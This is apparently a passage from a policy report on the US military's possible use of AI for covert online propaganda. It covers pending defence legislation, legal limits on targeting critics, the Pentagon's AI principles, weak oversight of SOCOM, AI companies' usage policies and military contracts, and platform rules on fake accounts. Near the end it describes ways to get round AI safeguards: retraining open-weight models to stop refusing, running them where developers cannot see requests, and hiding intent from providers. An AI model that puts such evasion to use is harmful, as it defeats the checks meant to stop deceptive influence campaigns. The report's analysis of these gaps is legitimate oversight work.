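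Proposals for fiscal 2027 would apply more directly to influence work. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The text that went to the full House in June, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes several amendments from the House Armed Services Committee's package *FY27 ISO EN BLOC 1*.

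One amendment orders a study of whether officers as junior as colonels could approve "tactical information operations". The four-star officers who lead the combatant commands currently hold that power. According to the amendment's findings, this causes delays, and messages can go out of date before anyone approves them. The findings also list legal, diplomatic and escalation risks that may justify keeping senior officers involved. Delegating approval would address SOCOM's complaint about the speed of the internet more cautiously than using autonomous agents, because a person would still approve the work.

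Another amendment would replace "military information support operations" (MISO) with "psychological and cognitive warfare" in the legal list of special operations activities. Section 398, which contains the reporting duties and the ban on influencing Americans, would still refer to MISO. If Congress changes only the list, someone may eventually argue that cognitive warfare is a different activity and that section 398's limits don't apply to it. A third amendment would require the defense secretary to decide within 180 days whether information is a domain of warfare, like land or sea.

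In the package, the committee also asks SOCOM to brief it by 15 January 2027 on AI for "human domain mapping". This would combine surveys, ethnographic research and public information with maps to show local opinion and networks of influence, and to forecast how a population will behave. It resembles SOCOM's request for models of entire societies. The committee wants to know whether SOCOM can field such tools faster, so it is encouraging this work as well as overseeing it.

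*Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has sections on a cognitive warfare strategy and on notifying Congress about sensitive military operations. The Senate and House bills would also both repeal some existing reporting requirements. The House Armed Services Committee proposed dropping a required briefing on how the Pentagon plans to counter adversaries in the information environment because it considered the briefing outdated.

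None of this was law by mid-November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the Pentagon's funding together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts.

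### A critic's "profiles, networks, and systems"

SOCOM's request for access to its critics covers activities that fall under different rules. Reading a public profile requires the least authority. The military treats public posts as open-source information, and the House Armed Services Committee package would have intelligence analysts learn to use purchased data the same way.

Bought data can reveal far more than a profile. A broker might sell records of where a phone is each night, which would identify the owner of an anonymous account. Government lawyers have generally argued that agencies don't need a warrant for data that anyone can buy. Civil liberties groups object that this lets the government buy data it couldn't constitutionally seize. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

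Breaking into an account or a computer is a military cyber operation. Section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code allows such operations outside areas of fighting "when appropriately authorized", and it lists information operations among their purposes. SOCOM could therefore ask for a hack to support an influence campaign, but the hack would need its own authorisation, separate from approval of the campaign's messages. A sensitive hack would also need its own notice to Congress.

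A persona that joins a critic's private group is an intermediate case, because SOCOM would struggle to describe that deception as reading public material.

If the critic is American, the request raises serious legal problems. SOCOM wants to use what it learns to write a message that will influence "that specific individual", and section 398 forbids unsigned messages designed to change an American's opinion. Gathering the information could also be illegal. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, including by criticising the Pentagon, although it makes exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement. Hacking the person's account would generally require a court order.

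Journalists get no special protection as such. What matters is who they are and whom they write for.

| Critic | Does section 398 ban a clandestine message meant to influence them? |
|---|---|
| A teacher in Ohio | Yes |
| An American blogger living in Manila | Yes, because the ban on influencing Americans' opinions has no geographic limit |
| A Filipino reporter for a New York newspaper | Yes, if the aim is to influence the paper's coverage for Americans |
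| A Filipino reporter for a Manila newspaper | No |
| An anonymous account | Unclear, because the section has no rule for doubtful cases |

Anonymous accounts would be the most common problem, since many people who argue online don't give their real names. A post in Tagalog at midday in Manila could come from California. A cautious command would leave such accounts alone or answer them openly, but a fast automated system would have to guess people's nationality thousands of times a day. Each wrong guess could result in SOCOM aiming a message at an American, which the law does not allow.

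### Foreign audiences and international law

International law in principle offers foreigners more protection than American law does. It bars states from using coercion to interfere in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system. The International Court of Justice applied this rule against the United States in 1986 over its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

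Lawyers disagree about whether propaganda can be coercive. The traditional view is that it usually isn't, because people remain free to ignore it. Others think a secret lie can remove a choice, for example by giving voters the wrong election date. The argument is stronger when the lie could kill people, such as a false claim about a vaccine during a pandemic.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference and to receive information across borders. The United States has ratified it but maintains that the treaty does not govern how it treats people outside American territory. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets its reach more broadly. Even under that interpretation, it is debatable whether trying to persuade someone with a lie interferes with their opinion. Filing false complaints to get a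 critic's account closed would be a clearer violation, since it would stop the person from speaking.

These arguments matter more in diplomacy than in court. A Filipino who read the Pentagon's posts about Sinovac would struggle to find a court that could hear a claim against the United States.

### The Responsible AI framework

SOCOM's second assurance depended on policy, which a defense secretary can change without Congress. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 plan set out how the department would apply them. The first principle requires staff to use appropriate judgement and care, and they remain responsible for what the AI does. The last requires that they be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

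SOCOM's August 2025 promise of human oversight was a fair summary of this framework, but the principles don't require a person to approve every message. An officer who approved a campaign, read a small sample of the replies and kept a way to shut the system down could plausibly claim to have followed them.

The Pentagon has a stricter-sounding directive that requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It does not apply here because software that writes comments is not a weapon under the directive.

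Secretary Hegseth changed the emphasis in January 2026 with a new AI strategy for the department. In it, he ranked moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. He kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to write contracts that let it use AI for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier would prefer limits.

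The strategy did not formally repeal the 2020 principles, so an officer can still be responsible for an AI system and have to be able to turn it off. But the practical limits on AI-written propaganda are now closer to the legal limits, which are very loose for foreign audiences. SOCOM's statement predates the strategy, so it is poor evidence of how much human review the command would require now.

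Congress may add a more concrete check. The U.S. House bill includes a pilot programme for technology that authenticates "human authorization for consequential actions" and shows who gave it. If the Pentagon applied this technology to influence work, an investigator could find out which officer had approved a campaign. The technology would be less useful for showing whether the officer had read the messages.

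### Who watches what SOCOM buys

Civilian control of SOCOM's purchases is weak. SOCOM's military commander holds the power to buy equipment, whereas civilian secretaries hold it in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The assistant secretary of defense for special operations is supposed to provide civilian oversight but has no purchasing authority. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) concludes that this official's office "cannot effectively perform" all of its duties in this area.

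One reason is the office's limited access to meetings. In February 2025, it asked to attend a briefing for SOCOM's acquisition executive about a programme it had singled out for special attention. The executive refused. SOCOM said it had split its monthly reviews into two parts and reserved the second for its own officials. It said the office still received the same information as before. In November 2025, the office learned of a two-day meeting about a troubled aircraft programme only after it was over. SOCOM said the talks with contractors were too sensitive for a wider audience.

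The office also had only two positions for monitoring SOCOM's purchases in March 2026, and those staff actively followed 11 of more than 80 unclassified programmes. Thirteen people had held the assistant secretary's job since 2017. An online portal was supposed to help the office keep track, but SOCOM's staff had not kept the portal's cost figures up to date.

GAO studied nine of SOCOM's most expensive programmes, including gunships and small submarines, but not influence software. Eight of the nine had met their cost goals. The larger ones typically cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the research projects that SOCOM invites through its announcement. The findings are still worrying for smaller projects, because an office that can't get into meetings about aircraft is unlikely to notice a small software experiment.

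The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, including one to write clear rules for the office's access to information. In February 2026, the office gained a second deputy assistant secretary, whose duties include overseeing SOCOM's resources and capabilities. But an official had told GAO in January that there was no intention to add positions for monitoring purchases.

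## Can AI companies and social platforms refuse?

To run online propaganda, SOCOM needs language models to write the messages and accounts or advertisements to deliver them, and private companies control most of both. Few officials watch what SOCOM buys, so a company's refusal to take part could be a stronger check than the Pentagon's own oversight.

### What the AI companies forbid

AI companies publish usage policies that say what customers may not do with their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on propaganda. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) are more general. The policy for xAI's Grok models now appears under the name SpaceXSI (2026) because xAI has become part of SpaceX.

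| Company | Date of current policy | Closest rule to covert influence work | Exceptions in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | No "fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" that mislead people about who is behind them | Contracts with some government customers can change the restrictions |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | No use to "manipulate or deceive people" | Case by case; national security work needs OpenAI's approval |
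| Google | 17 December 2024 | No claiming that AI content was "created solely by a human, in order to deceive" | Possible where public benefits outweigh the harm |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | 14 August 2026 | No "creating fake accounts" or misleading others about the use of AI | None stated for governments |

Anthropic's rules cover much of SOCOM's wish list. They forbid fake personas even when what the persona says is true, because people are still misled about who is speaking. Customers may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content" meant to sway public opinion, or plant material under a false origin for search engines and AI systems to repeat. SOCOM would violate the rules if it put an article about the harbour on an imitation local newspaper so that chatbots would cite it, or if it built the software for someone else to do so. An embassy could still have Claude draft its replies, as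 long as the embassy signed them.

A site like Al-Fassel is a harder case because its "About" page names the US government but not the military. Anthropic might or might not consider that concealment. It also bans spreading content through seemingly independent outlets to hide a common source, and the seven linked sites appear to do this. There is no evidence that their operators used Claude.

OpenAI's rules don't mention influence operations by name. Its bans on deceit and impersonation would cover a fake dock worker, but they apply less clearly to an accurate but slanted article. Its ban on political campaigning wouldn't cover an argument about fuel in a harbour, because OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the term to mass messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

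Google's ban on impersonating an individual, living or dead, doesn't cover an invented widow. Its rule against passing off AI text as human would apply to her messages, unless the operator's staff edited each one and argued that it was no longer written by a machine alone. Google also forbids deceptive claims that promote harmful health practices, a rule that would probably have covered much of the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines.

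xAI's policy bans "espionage", although the company supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. It is hard to believe that the same terms apply to its military customers.

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise on government propaganda. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may allow selected agencies to do. The company says its other restrictions still apply, including the one on "disinformation campaigns".

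The promise follows an example, so it may cover only one kind of contract. The page applies only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low tier in Anthropic's system for grading a model's potential dangers, and the company's strongest models are above that tier. The term "disinformation" may also exclude fake personas that make true statements.

OpenAI set out its rules for governments in its July 2026 Principles for National Security Partnerships. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They don't rule out influencing foreigners, and OpenAI says they "do not categorically exclude" intelligence or military operations.

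In its principles, OpenAI warns that human reviewers may "lack the bandwidth to assess" what an AI produces, and says it will consider whether they can exercise real judgement. SOCOM's system would have this problem, because reviewers with 10,000 replies to read each day could not judge them properly. But OpenAI is mainly concerned with decisions that affect someone's liberty, safety or legal rights, and it might not count posting a comment about a harbour as one.

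OpenAI does act against other governments' propaganda. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes banning accounts, probably from China, that wrote short comments and designed systems for monitoring social media, both of which SOCOM asked for. No AI company is known to have closed an American military account for similar work.

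### Contracts for "any lawful use"

A military contract can replace a company's public rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build AI prototypes for the armed forces. SOCOM amended its wish list two weeks later, as DefenseScoop noted, but only the timing connects the amendment to the contracts.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 heavily redacted pages of contracts, which The Intercept sued to obtain. The contracts' stated purposes include warfighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. The Intercept reported no clause on influence operations. It found that an amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside combatant commands, such as SOCOM.

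By then the Pentagon was pressing for fewer restrictions on its use of AI. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints" and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add "any lawful use" language to the department's AI contracts.

A contract that permits any lawful use permits a lot of propaganda abroad, because American law allows so much of it. A supplier that had signed such a contract would have had little contractual basis for objecting even to the campaign against Chinese vaccines.

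Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted such terms and that only Anthropic had refused. Google apparently gave up more control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from its contract for classified networks. The contract lets the military use OpenAI's AI for "all lawful purposes", with limits on autonomous weapons, high-stakes decisions and surveillance of Americans. SOCOM would break the terms if it used the system to monitor an American critic, even with data it had bought. The surveillance limit doesn't protect a critic in Manila who isn't American. OpenAI also runs its own safety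 software on the system, so it could in theory block propaganda that the contract allows.

A contract document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

No contract text made public expressly permits or forbids influence operations. The redacted pages could contain such a clause, and the public has seen even less of the later agreements. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about its contracts with eight AI companies beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She requested the full text and asked detailed questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but none about propaganda (Warren, 2026).

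Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" and banned the government from using its services, until a federal judge overturned the designation in August. The episode is evidence that Anthropic will give up military business over some uses, but because the dispute wasn't about propaganda, it is weak evidence that the company would do so over fake accounts abroad. Other suppliers have also seen how expensive a refusal can be.

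President Trump has also made it harder for a company to withdraw its product once the military relies on it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, he told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A company that discovered the military was using its model to run a thousand personas might therefore have no right to switch it off.

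The same memorandum forbids national security agencies from using American AI "to censor free speech". A critic could cite that against a system built to "suppress dissenting arguments". But burying an argument under replies isn't censorship in the usual legal sense, and the surrounding text concerns Americans' rights. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue.

### Models that nobody can switch off

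If every AI company refused, SOCOM could still run an open-weight model on its own machines, where the developer couldn't see the requests. It could also train the model to stop refusing. IntelEye used a Chinese model for its Israeli personas.

A Chinese model would be an awkward choice for the American military, but the military has other options. Meta has let American national security agencies and their contractors use its open Llama models since November 2024, despite its general ban on military uses. The June memorandum allows agencies to adapt open-source AI or develop their own. Reflection, one of the companies with a classified agreement, is a startup that makes open-source AI, according to DW. However, Warren pointed out in July that it had not yet released a model.

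A refusal would still deprive SOCOM of the supplier's engineers and leave it with open models, the best of which are some months behind the best closed ones. That could matter in a long argument with a well-informed critic, but it would matter much less for short comments, which small models on ordinary computers already write well.

Contractors could also open ordinary accounts with the AI companies. The public rules would then apply in full, but a company could enforce them only if it noticed the violation. A request for an article on instant payments, like the one La Tilde published, looks the same as a request from a bank's marketing department. OpenAI and Anthropic have caught foreign operators partly because the operators typed their plans and work reports into the chatbot, which a careful contractor wouldn't do.

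### The platforms' rules on fake accounts

Messages posted on social media are subject to the platform's rules, whichever model writes them. Meta bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the organised use of fake accounts to manipulate public debate. X also bans fake accounts that mislead people. Neither rule exempts the US government, and both apply even if everything the accounts post is true.

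Social platforms have enforced their rules against the US military, but slowly and quietly. Twitter approved some military accounts before the 2022 removals, and Facebook complained privately about the Covid accounts. X removed the ones aimed at Filipinos only when Reuters asked about them, roughly four years after most had appeared.

Platforms have also been more cautious about naming those responsible for US operations than for Russian ones. Three months after the 2022 removals, Meta reported links to individuals associated with the US military, but it didn't name a command or a contractor. It has publicly named Russian organisations such as the Internet Research Agency, and in December 2022 it named two Russian companies behind Doppelgänger.

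There are too few American cases to measure a bias, and Meta may have had better evidence about the Russians. But the private complaints look like special treatment, since Meta would be unlikely to give an Iranian propaganda office a warning and wait for it to stop. Meta may have held back because the Pentagon said many of its accounts were for counterterrorism, which an American company might not want to disrupt.

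Some platforms now have more to lose by opposing the Pentagon, because their owners supply the military with AI. These include X, which SpaceX owns through xAI, and YouTube, which Google owns. There is no public evidence that these contracts have affected the removal of fake accounts, though outsiders would struggle to tell if they had.

### When the military buys its audience

Advertising avoids most of the platforms' defences against fake accounts. A contractor can advertise a website under its own company name, with a valid payment card, so there is no fake account for the software to detect.

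The main rules that could cover this propaganda are those on political advertising. In many countries, Meta requires anyone who advertises about elections, politics or certain social issues to confirm their identity and state who paid. Google's rules mostly concern elections. An advertisement for an article about a delayed Chinese-built hospital in Bogotá mentions no candidate, so a reviewer could reasonably treat it as ordinary news promotion. Even a correct disclosure may not help much, because few readers in Colombia would know that General Dynamics Information Technology, the advertiser in Google's records, runs propaganda for the Pentagon.

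The platforms can see much more than the researchers who studied those sites. DiResta could only infer that someone had paid to promote the posts on X, but X has the invoices and knows which audiences the buyer chose. X, Google and Meta can't see the government contract behind an invoice unless they ask for it.

Outsiders depend on the platforms' public advertising archives, which vary in quality. Meta keeps political advertisements in its archive for seven years, but in most countries it shows other advertisements only while they are running. A campaign that Meta doesn't classify as political can therefore disappear from public view when it ends. X's archive is worse, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly because the archive fell short of European transparency rules.

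Labels could reach readers who never open an "About" page. Meta labels news outlets that it believes are under a government's editorial control, and a site written by a military contractor would seem to qualify. Twitter had similar labels but dropped them in April 2023. A platform could go further and require anyone advertising on behalf of a government to name that government in the ad. Contractors could lie about their client, but deceiving the platform would give it a clear reason to close their account.
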